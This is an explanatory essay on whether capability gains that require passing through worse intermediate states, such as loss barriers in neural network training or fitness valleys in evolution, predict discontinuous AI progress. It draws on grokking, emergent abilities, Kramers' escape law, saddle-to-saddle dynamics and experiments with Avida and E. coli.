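# Do capability gains that require passing through worse intermediate states predict discontinuous AI progress?

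## What it means for a better solution to be surrounded by worse ones

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is discontinuous when one advance lifts a measure of performance far above its past trend. One proposed cause is that worse solutions separate the best solution so far from a better one. If every small change to the current solution makes it worse, a method that improves in small steps will stay put, perhaps for a very long time, until something carries it past the worse solutions to the better one. Biologists have argued about this situation since the 1930s. It came up again in machine learning because some neural networks appear to behave this way, going a long time without visible improvement and then improving suddenly.

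### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It combines an input, such as a sentence converted into numbers, with the parameters through a long series of simple calculations to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training is the search for parameter values that give good outputs. Engineers start from random values and choose a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong and small when they are right. The usual search method is gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of examples, so the direction is a bit noisy and a step occasionally raises the loss.

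In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. One table, with 9,312 entries, covered division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock face with 97 hours. The researchers trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the other half to see whether it had learned the rule. A network that only memorises the training half can bring its training loss close to zero while its test loss stays high.

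One common remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps enlarging it. This favours simpler solutions. In one of the tasks that Power and colleagues studied, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. A similar method adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, and gradient descent then lowers the sum of the two.

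Scale loosely refers to a model's number of parameters, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. These do not always increase together. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the language model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train.

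### Wright's peaks and valleys

The standard picture of a search like this comes from genetics. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew a map for a congress talk because the organiser feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) examines the resulting paper closely. Each location on the map is a combination of genes, its neighbours are the combinations that differ by one gene replacement, and its height is how well the organism does. Natural selection takes a species uphill to the nearest peak, but will not take it down through a valley to reach a higher one. Wright thought that in small, partly isolated groups, random changes might carry one group downhill and within reach of a better peak. Biologists still disagree about how often that happens.

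A landscape represents each possible solution as a location and its quality as a height. For a neural network, the locations are the possible parameter settings and the height is the loss. Lower loss is better, so good solutions lie at the bottom of basins, and the worse solutions between them form ridges.

Wright drew his map in two dimensions, although his own conservative figures implied about 9,000. Pigliucci, drawing on later mathematical work by Sergey Gavrilets, argues that intuitions from the flat map fail in so many dimensions. He adds that the problem of crossing between peaks may disappear altogether, because a path can avoid the valley by going in a direction the map leaves out. A network with 400,000 parameters has 400,000 directions to move in, and a solution is surrounded by worse ones only if every route out of it gets worse.

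Whether worse solutions surround a better one also depends on how long a step can be. In one of Wright's small diagrams, with 32 gene combinations, each combination is one replacement away from five others and two replacements away from ten more. An organism that could change one or two genes at once would have fifteen neighbours and could cross some valleys in a single step.

### Barriers, plateaus and saddles

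A barrier is a region of worse solutions that a learner taking short steps must cross to get from one good solution to a better one. Suppose five positions in a row have losses of 5, 6, 7, 4 and 2. A learner that starts at the position with loss 5 and moves only to adjacent positions with lower loss never reaches the one with loss 2. If its steps are noisy, it may eventually get past the position with loss 7. The starting position is then a metastable state, which means that it isn't the best solution but the learner leaves it only when noise carries it over a barrier.

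Weight decay can create a barrier of this kind, as Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, show for deep linear networks, a simplified type that researchers can analyse exactly. With three layers, the loss from a single feature of the data is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda-\eta)^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lambda^{2/3}$$

where λ is how strongly the network has picked up the feature, η is the feature's real strength in the data, and β is the strength of the weight penalty. Set η and β both to 1. A network that ignores the feature (λ = 0) has a loss of 0.50. At λ = 0.04 the loss is about 0.52, and at λ = 0.6 it is down to about 0.44. A faint grasp of the feature is worse than none, because close to zero the penalty rises faster than the error falls.

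On a plateau, the loss can keep falling without first rising, but it falls slowly. If each step reduces the loss by 0.001, going from 5 to 4 takes a thousand steps. The slope may then steepen, and the loss may fall from 4 to 3 in ten steps.

A saddle is a point that is flat in all directions but still has a way down, like the middle of a mountain pass. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, illustrate it with the surface 5x² − y², which rises along x, falls along y and is level at the centre. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, with a step of 0.05 times the slope, the height drops from 5 to almost exactly 0 within ten steps. It has only reached −0.014 by step 50, but it passes −1 at step 73 and keeps falling faster. A graph of the height shows a long stall and then a sudden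 drop, even though the height falls at every step.

A stall followed by a drop is poor evidence of a barrier. Dauphin and colleagues warn that the flat ground around a saddle can pass for a local minimum, the bottom of a basin with higher ground on all sides. They also give a reason to expect saddles to be far more common, because at a local minimum the surface must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were a coin toss, ten directions would all curve upwards about once in a thousand times, and a hundred directions less than once in 10³⁰. Real networks are not random surfaces, so measurements must check this expectation.

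### Where the worse state can lie

People use the valley picture for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The idea applies most literally to a single training run. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, so a region of higher loss can delay its progress toward a better solution.

A worse intermediate can also appear in a series of increasingly large models. Wei and colleagues describe one in instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. It lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it only at around 100 billion. Engineers train each size separately, so no network could get stuck in the dip. But a laboratory that tried the method only on small models would have had good reason to drop it. The dip also depended on more than size, since another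 group soon got instruction following out of smaller models of a different design.

The worse intermediate states can also be designs that a research field passes through over its history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group that studies the future of AI, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) might come only after precursors that nobody can use, just as half a word processor is useless as a word processor. Such a barrier would work quite differently from one in a training run, because engineers can aim at a distant goal, fund prototypes that perform badly, and borrow parts from elsewhere, while gradient descent follows only the local slope.

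### The quantity the optimiser lowers and the quantity people watch

"Worse" also needs a measure, and the obvious choice is often wrong. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training data early but performs well on unseen data only much later, often abruptly. Power and colleagues trained a network on the division table, and it got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It had hardly any success on the test half until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only near a million. Its test loss worsened for much of that time, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

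Judged by test loss, this network went through a long valley, but the test loss played no part in the training. Gradient descent lowers the training loss (plus the penalty, if there is one), and that can keep falling while the test loss climbs, so the optimiser never has to go uphill. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to this kind of mismatch. They plot both losses against the overall size of a network's parameters. Typically, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small parameters and then low and flat, while the test loss is U-shaped, low only at intermediate sizes. A network with large parameters can therefore have a low training loss and a high test loss. If its parameters slowly shrink towards the middle of the range, its test loss falls while its training loss stays low.

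This doesn't rule out a barrier in the quantity the optimiser actually lowers. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that such a barrier causes grokking, and *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also treats grokking as escape from a metastable state. But a rising test loss is not evidence for either account.

The same gap between measures appears across model sizes. On six tasks where small models scored close to chance, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answers. The loss fell with size even among the small models whose scores had not improved.

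### Emergent abilities and discontinuities

An emergent ability is one that is near chance in smaller models and appears over a narrow range of larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the definition by Wei and colleagues the most used in the academic literature. Their definition adds that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Their examples include arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but improved only at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. The definition doesn't require intermediate models to do worse than smaller ones, since performance can stay flat before it rises.

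Grokking happens within one training run, and emergence happens across a set of models. The discontinuities that matter for AI as a whole happen in calendar time, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses their size in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years actually passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large, and reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. AI Impacts treats measures that go from zero to something separately, since every new invention does that on some measure.

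Catching up after a stall does not count as a discontinuity. If the same measure stood still for fifty years and then gained 100 units in a day, the discontinuity would be zero, because the old trend would have reached that level by then anyway. It would have to gain more than 120 units to pass the ten-year mark. This weakens the argument from barriers to discontinuities, because a barrier explains the wait and the sudden gain but not why the measure would end up above its old trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on how abruptly AI might reach AGI, also distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous.

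### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for expecting jumps in AI runs as follows.

1. Worse solutions surround the better ones, so a learner that moves by short steps cannot improve without first getting worse.
2. Learners therefore stall, and jump once they get across.
3. Jumps in single abilities add up to jumps in AI as a whole.
4. The jumps come without warning.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. The ring of worse solutions may have gaps, as Pigliucci suspects is the case for Wright's peaks. If the ring is complete, the solutions in it may be only slightly worse, so that ordinary noise carries a network past them without a noticeable stall. Performance beyond the ring may also improve gradually rather than suddenly.

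AI's overall usefulness can also rise smoothly even when individual abilities jump. If it depended equally on a thousand abilities that each jumped at a different time, it would rise in steps of a tenth of a percent and look smooth. It would jump only if many abilities depended on the same missing piece, or if one ability mattered far more than the rest. Even an abrupt change in test accuracy could come with warning, because something else in the network may be changing slowly and steadily, and someone who knew where to look could measure it.

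An early item in the list can also fail while later ones hold. The learner on the saddle met no barrier, but its loss still stalled and then dropped sharply. AI progress could include many sudden, hard-to-predict gains that have nothing to do with worse intermediate states.

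## Theory: what crossing a barrier predicts about the timing of jumps

If a barrier traps a learner until noise carries it across, the wait should follow a law that chemists found in the nineteenth century while studying reaction rates. The law predicts how long such waits last, how much they vary and what shortens them. Several mechanisms with no barrier also produce a long stall and a sudden jump, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly distinguish them from barrier crossing.

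### The Kramers–Arrhenius law

Picture a learner at the bottom of a basin. Noise keeps pushing it up the side, and the slope keeps pulling it back. Suppose it manages to climb a small height T about once in every 2.7 tries (the number e). To climb 2T it has to succeed twice running, which happens once in e² tries, and to climb a barrier of height H it needs about e^(H/T) tries. After each failure it slides back and starts afresh. The average wait is therefore

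$$\text{mean wait} \approx C\,e^{H/T}$$

where T is the noise level and C, the prefactor, is roughly the length of one try. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the rigorous versions, one of which also divides time into repeated attempts. C depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom of the basin and at the pass, and mathematicians fully proved the formula for C in many dimensions only in 2004. H is the height of the lowest pass. Of all the routes out of the basin, it belongs to the one whose highest point is lowest, so one low pass among thousands of directions is enough to shorten the wait.

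Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses random batches of examples, and averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B. Each step adds a random displacement whose variance grows with the square of the learning rate, which sets the step size, but a higher rate also covers the same ground in fewer steps. T is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) derives an escape time of this form, with the batch size in the numerator of the exponent and the learning rate in the denominator.

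Small changes in the settings then have very large effects on the wait. If C is 1 step and the mean wait is 100 steps, H/T is about 4.6. Doubling the batch size halves T, which doubles H/T and squares the wait, to 10,000 steps. Doubling the batch size again raises the wait to 100 million steps.

Only a narrow range of barriers would therefore produce a visible stall and jump. With C at 1 step, waits between 100 and a million steps need H/T between 4.6 and 13.8. A learner crosses lower barriers almost unnoticed and stays stuck behind much higher ones for the whole of training. When there are several barriers in a row, the longest wait makes up most of the total, since waits of 100 and 10,000 steps add up to little more than 10,000. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds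 on the time SGD takes to reach the best solution, and both bounds depend mainly on the obstacles that are hardest to cross.

### Why knowing the average wait does not help much

Because every attempt starts afresh, the time already spent waiting doesn't affect how much longer the wait will last. Berglund cites a theorem by Martin Day that states this precisely for weak noise: the chance of waiting longer than s times the mean is e^(−s). If the mean wait at a barrier is 10,000 steps, a learner that has already waited 10,000 steps will wait another 10,000 on average.

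Someone who knew that mean exactly would still forecast the timing of a jump poorly. Five per cent of jumps come before 0.05 times the mean and five per cent after 3 times the mean, so a 90% interval runs from about 500 to 30,000 steps. More data about the same barrier would not narrow this interval.

Watching the learner closely gives little warning either. *Gumbel distribution in exit problems* (Bakhtin, 2013) discusses a theorem that the time a rare successful crossing takes grows only with the logarithm of 1/noise. The wait before a crossing, by contrast, grows exponentially, and the learner's failed attempts look the same early and late in the wait.

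A forecaster can predict the behaviour of many runs in aggregate. Of a thousand identical networks at this barrier, about 63% will have jumped by the mean wait. If a laboratory trains a hundred of them in parallel, the first jump comes on average after a hundredth of the mean wait. Large populations of organisms can cross fitness valleys sooner than small ones for much the same reason.

### Noise that changes with the loss

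The simple law assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which is not true of SGD. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) showed that for a squared-error loss, the noise is roughly proportional to the loss itself. The wait then depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the bottom, raised to a power that grows with batch size divided by learning rate. If the power is 20, climbing from a loss of 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the wait by about 7, while the same increase from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies it by nearly 10²¹.

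This is awkward for any theory in which noise frees a network that has already memorised its training data, because little noise remains when training loss is near zero. Other corrections imply shorter waits. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) finds that the wait grows as a power of the barrier height, which is much slower than exponentially, and *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that theories built on infinitely small steps underestimate how often real SGD escapes. The simple law therefore does not reliably predict the wait for a particular network. Its prediction that the wait is memoryless is probably more reliable, since that requires only rare successes and a fresh start after each failure.

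### A network trapped on purpose

In June 2026, Ersoy and Wiesner ran the most direct test of the law in this setting. They used a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and two features to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap the network, they first trained it under a weight penalty just strong enough (0.361) to eliminate the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and kept training. From a random start, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). From the trap, it stayed at one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other. When they eliminated both features first, the network recovered them one at a time, which took more than 10,000 epochs in total.

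Another run, with only 25 training examples, came closer to grokking. The trapped network's test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply towards it. The run reproduced grokking's late drop in test error but not its memorisation, because this network could not memorise its training data.

They then measured the average escape time over 50 random seeds at each of five learning rates. If the law holds, the logarithm of the wait plotted against batch size divided by learning rate should form a straight line, and a straight line fitted the five points with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be perfect). This is good support for the law, but weaker than it looks, because a wait proportional to 1/learning rate, with no barrier, would score about 0.91 on the same points. The batch size was always 64, so nobody has yet checked the prediction that doubling it squares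 the wait. An even sharper test would be whether the 50 waits at a single setting have a standard deviation equal to their mean, as memoryless waits do.

A bigger problem is that the slope of the line implies an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, while Ersoy and Wiesner calculate only about 0.003 along the easiest route. They attribute the fifty-fold gap to the curvature of the landscape in the network's many other directions. But in Kramers' law, curvature is part of the prefactor, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The gap may instead come from their estimate of the noise level, which sets the scale of the measured barrier.

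Their printed equations do not match either. Equation 1 is the loss given earlier, ½(λ − η)² + (β/2)λ^(2/3), with λ the learned strength of a feature, η its real strength and β the penalty. Its slope is zero where

$$\lambda-\eta+\tfrac{\beta}{3}\,\lambda^{-1/3}=0$$

but their equation 2 has β in place of β/3, and the saddle they report at λ ≈ 0.41 satisfies neither version. Using equation 1 with its own slope, for the feature of strength 0.8 and a penalty of 0.32, the loss is 0.320 at λ = 0, about 0.321 at the saddle near λ = 0.0024, and about 0.131 at the better minimum near λ = 0.68. On this reading there is a real barrier, but it is only about 0.001 high, with a drop of 0.19 beyond it.

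Equation 2 fits the experiment better in one respect. It implies that the weaker feature disappears at a penalty of about 0.35, and the network actually lost it at 0.36, while equation 1 implies about 1.05. But equation 2 corresponds to a penalty three times as heavy. At a penalty of 0.32, that would mean the network escaped from a state with a loss of 0.32 to a worse one with a loss of 0.34. Until this is resolved, the experiment is better evidence that starting points can cause long delays than that the delay came from a barrier of known height.

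Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, had already proved a contrasting result for deep linear networks with a small enough penalty and learning rate. SGD can jump from a solution with more features to one with fewer, but the chance of jumping back is zero. Once the network has nearly lost a feature, the data do almost nothing to restore it, and the penalty shrinks what remains to zero. They conclude that the physicists' model of SGD as steady random motion, which Ersoy and Wiesner rely on, is inadequate. The two results can both be right, since a penalty of 0.32 is close to the point where the feature vanishes and hardly counts as small. A memorising network that later finds a simpler rule would also be expected to jump to fewer features, but Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for such a jump can be "absurdly large".

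The main limit on what this work shows about ordinary training is that Ersoy and Wiesner had to put the network in the trap. It never got stuck from a random start. For nonlinear networks, they cite earlier evidence of similar abrupt changes as the penalty varies, but they give no measurements of escape times.

### Jumps from one saddle to the next

Deep linear networks also jump when there is no barrier at all. Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out the mathematics for carefully chosen starting weights, and a two-layer network with a single feature of strength s is enough to see it. Let the two layers have equal weights, so that their product λ is the strength the network gives the feature. With very small steps, gradient descent then changes λ at the rate

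$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=2\lambda(s-\lambda)$$

Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, both gradients are too. λ grows exponentially, but from a value near zero. If s is 1 and λ starts at one millionth, λ takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to about 0.41. In the next 2.2 units, λ reaches 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.005. A second feature, half as strong and starting from the same value, reaches half its full strength at about 13 units, compared with 6.9 for the first. The loss therefore falls in steps, without ever rising.

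Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, extended this to random initial weights. They proved that a network with very small initial weights leaves the saddle at zero by learning one feature, and conjectured that it then moves from saddle to saddle, adding a feature each time. In one experiment, a four-layer network learned a table of numbers with three underlying features, and its loss showed three plateaus. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes the same stepwise learning in a simpler type of network.

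Jumps from saddles are far easier to forecast than jumps across barriers. In the two-layer example, starting with λ ten times smaller delays the jump by only 1.15 units, and the logarithm of λ follows a straight line that a forecaster could extend to the date of the jump. Random noise barely changes this. Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai (2018), in *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line*, analyse a learner that starts at an unstable point and escapes through weak noise. The typical escape time grows with the logarithm of 1/noise, and the spread around it stays about the same however long the wait. With noise of 0.001, the chance of waiting twice the typical time is on the order of one in a thousand, compared with a 14% chance of waiting twice the mean at a barrier.

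Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to look up answers. Each string had several possible answers, and a two-character code showed which one was right. The networks quickly learned the list of candidates, then guessed evenly among them for thousands of steps, ignoring the code, before learning to use it for all the strings at around the same time. Raising the learning rate about sevenfold, which adds noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Noise should shorten the wait at a barrier, so Sahasrabudhe rules one out. Curvature measurements support this conclusion, because there was a downhill direction throughout the plateau, though it curved hundreds of times less than the most sharply curved direction.

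A higher learning rate also means bigger steps, so this test did not isolate the effect of noise. The waits also varied more across seeds than the simple theory of saddles suggests, with a standard deviation between 22% and 71% of the mean, though each condition had only three seeds. There was still plenty of warning before the jump, because about halfway through the wait, shuffling the codes began to make the predictions worse, which showed that the network had started to use them.

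### Slow drift along the floor of a basin

Weight decay can also cause a late jump by the route that Liu and colleagues describe, moving a network steadily along a nearly flat floor of low training loss until its test loss falls too. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned this idea into a formula:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\,r\,w}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{start}}}{V_{\text{threshold}}}$$

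Here r is the learning rate, w the weight decay, V the sum of the squared parameters, and κ a correction for the optimiser, about 0.24 in their one-layer transformers. With r = 0.001, w = 1 and a tenfold fall in V, the delay is about 4,800 steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the delay to 9,600 steps. If the original 4,800-step delay came from crossing a barrier with a prefactor of one step, halving the learning rate would square the delay, to about 23 million steps.

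After calibration on one setting, the formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. When V was frozen or weight decay was switched off at the moment of memorisation, none of six runs grokked, while all three untouched runs did. Shrinking does not fully explain grokking, because the parameters also had to change direction by about 47 degrees, and in the frozen runs they turned only about 12 degrees.

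These interventions count against Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation of grokking, at least on arithmetic tasks. In their account the weight penalty creates the barrier, so removing the penalty should allow the network to generalise. Instead, removing it stopped the network from generalising at all.

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic using all the training examples at every step. This removes the batch noise that is supposed to carry a learner over a barrier, yet 297 of the 356 completed runs still grokked. In ten settings with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean and at most 18%, whereas memoryless escape would give 100%. The overall size of the parameters also fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation in all 14 of the runs where Kataria tracked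 it across a real delay. The timing did not exactly follow the formula of Truong and colleagues, in which grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate. It was instead roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

Drift can also be random. Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, proposes that a network first descends to the floor and then drifts randomly across it. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a distance that took 1,000 steps downhill would take a million on the flat. Those are roughly the figures that Power and colleagues reported for memorising and grokking. The argument relies on one pair of numbers and assumes that the network travels the same distance in both phases. It also requires noise along the floor, but Mori and colleagues find that SGD produces hardly any in flat directions.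 Others have compared grokking to a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, or to the slow settling of glass.

A jump in accuracy may not need a complicated loss landscape. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives a formula for how long test accuracy lags behind training accuracy in a simple linear model, where the loss is a single bowl. Training and test loss both decline smoothly, but test loss takes much longer to reach the level that counts as success.

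### Abilities that need several parts at once

Some tasks succeed only if every part goes right. If a task has ten independent parts and a model gets each right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Suppose p rises by 0.01 every thousand training steps. For the first 30,000 steps after p passes 0.5, the model seems to improve little, reaching only 11% on the whole task, and in the next 19,000 it goes from 11% to 90%. With more parts, the rise comes later and is sharper relative to the time before it. The rise is more gradual when the parts tend to fail together.

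Here the score jumps, but nothing inside the model changes suddenly, and anyone who tests the parts separately can anticipate the jump. At the saddle, by contrast, the layers multiply one another during training, so each slows the others' learning.

The timing changes if the learner gets credit only for the complete task, as can happen in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. With a 0.5 chance of getting each part right, it earns its first reward after 1,024 attempts on average, and until then it gets no signal for improving any part. That wait is memoryless, like the wait at a barrier, even though no intermediate state is worse than the starting point. A wide spread across seeds therefore isn't proof of a barrier, and an experimenter also needs to vary the noise and look for hidden progress. The table shows what the simplest form of each mechanism predicts.

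| Mechanism | Spread of jump times across random seeds | Effect of more noise | Hidden progress before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a barrier | Very wide: standard deviation about equal to the mean | Much shorter wait | None until the crossing itself, which is brief |
| Saddle to saddle | Narrow compared with a long wait, though Sahasrabudhe found 22–71% of the mean | Slightly shorter wait in simple theory; longer in Sahasrabudhe's transformers | Yes: a small component grows exponentially |
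| Steady drift along a basin floor | Narrow: typically 8% of the mean in Kataria's runs | Little effect | Yes: the parameters shrink steadily |
| Random walk along a basin floor | Wide | Shorter wait, roughly in proportion | Little that is steady enough to extrapolate |
| Several parts, each improving steadily | Narrow | Little effect | Yes: success on each part rises |
| Several parts, with credit only for the whole | Very wide, as at a barrier | Shorter wait if it makes the learner try more varied things | None before the first success |

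## Experiments on evolving bacteria, digital organisms and AI-written programs

A network in training is a single learner, so if the way to a better solution leads through worse ones, the whole network has to get worse first. In a population of organisms, most members can stay unchanged while a few carry a harmful mutation, and one of those few may then acquire a second mutation that makes the pair useful. Biologists can also undo a mutation or restart evolution from an earlier point, which lets them check whether a worse intermediate was necessary.

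### How a population crosses a valley

Suppose a population of asexual organisms needs two mutations to gain an advantage, and the first mutation alone lowers fitness (the expected rate of reproduction). In a small population, the first mutation can spread to every member by chance before the second arrives. In a large population this almost never happens, but the population can still acquire both mutations. The first mutation keeps appearing in a few individuals whose descendants soon die out, and very occasionally one of those descendants acquires the second mutation before that happens. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak described this process, called stochastic tunnelling, in 2004. *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues, 2013) models it in tumours, where cells with two alterations can arise even though cells with only the first never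 take over.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, give the mean wait in generations as

$$\text{mean wait}\approx\frac{\delta}{N\,\mu_1\,\mu_2\,s}$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the chances per generation of the first and second mutation. Each generation, Nμ₁ individuals acquire the first mutation. Selection works against their descendants, so each such line adds up to only about 1/δ individuals, counted generation by generation, before it dies out. Each of these has a chance μ₂ of acquiring the second mutation, and a new double mutant escapes accidental extinction with a probability of about s. The formula holds for large populations in which first mutations are still rare (Nμ₁ well below 1) and the intermediate is clearly harmful.

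With 100,000 organisms (N), a one-in-a-million chance of each mutation (μ₁ and μ₂), a final advantage of 10% (s) and an intermediate that is 1% worse than the starting type, the mean wait for the final type is a million generations. If the intermediate were as fit as the starting type, the wait would be 1/(Nμ₁√(μ₂s)), or about 32,000 generations.

Depth matters much less here than in Kramers' law. If the intermediate is 4% worse instead of 1%, the wait is only four times as long. In a population of 200, where the first mutation has to take over by chance, the same change raises the wait from about 3 million generations to about 365 million, because the chance of taking over falls exponentially with Nδ. For a large population, width is a much bigger obstacle than depth. With two harmful intermediates in a row, each 1% worse than the starting type, the wait in the example would be 10,000 times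 as long.

As at any barrier, the chance of crossing a valley still doesn't depend on how long a population has already waited. But Weissman and colleagues find that a large population will sometimes cross a valley even when a direct uphill path is open, so it doesn't have to be stuck first.

### Harmful steps in digital organisms

The formula assumes that there is a valley. To find out whether harmful steps matter in practice, researchers need a complete family tree, which they can record when they evolve computer programs. In Avida, a software platform, each digital organism is a short program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with others for processing time. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started 50 populations of 3,600 organisms from a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Organisms earned extra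 processing time by computing any of nine logic functions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's allowance, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU marks every position where two strings of bits agree.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the line from the ancestor to the first organism with EQU had 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may simply have spread alongside better mutations. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One of these came immediately before EQU and destroyed the organism's ability to compute NAND, a simpler function. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genome, so the population crossed the fitness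 valley by tunnelling. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first organism that computed EQU, it could no longer compute EQU.

They repeated this check in the other populations. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23, and undoing it eliminated EQU in three of those five. At least three populations therefore crossed a valley. The number may be higher, since the check covered only one step in each line of descent. Still, most populations did not need a harmful step at that point.

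Rewards for simpler functions mattered far more. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 further populations evolved it, even though they tried about 75% more genomes on average. When the researchers withheld rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU. The main obstacle to EQU was flat ground, where partial progress earned no reward, as in the last row of the table above.

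Undoing one mutation shows that it mattered to one lineage, but that lineage might have found another route without it. Covert, Lenski and colleagues ran a broader test in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), comparing ordinary Avida populations with populations in which the software disallowed harmful mutations. In the first experiment, according to Covert, the software replaced each harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. The ordinary populations still reached significantly higher fitness in the long run. Covert had already reported the same effect in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010).

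This is the clearest experimental evidence that blocking worse intermediates can hold back progress, though the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers greatly raised or lowered the mutation rate. Covert writes that without the rare harmful mutations that lead to later gains, evolution "stalls out, possibly for very long periods of time", and that nobody can predict which mutations those will be.

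A harmful mutation can also become beneficial while it is spreading. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated a population of RNA molecules in which initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones, without slowing adaptation. This was partly because many of the harmful mutations had become beneficial by the time they had spread through the whole population.

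### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

The best-known long wait for a new ability in experimental evolution occurred in *E. coli*. Since 1988, twelve initially identical populations have been growing in a liquid that contains little glucose but plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For about 30,000 generations, none of the populations used the citrate. Around generation 31,000, some cells in one population began using it. By generation 33,000, their descendants were dominant and the population had grown several-fold.

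Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski, who reported this in 2008, considered two explanations. The mutation might be extremely rare but equally likely at any time and in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that population. To test this, they revived cells frozen at different points in the experiment and let them evolve again. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells from 60 early clones. Later clones evolved the trait significantly more often, though still rarely. A mutation that made the trait more likely to evolve had apparently arisen by about generation 20,000.

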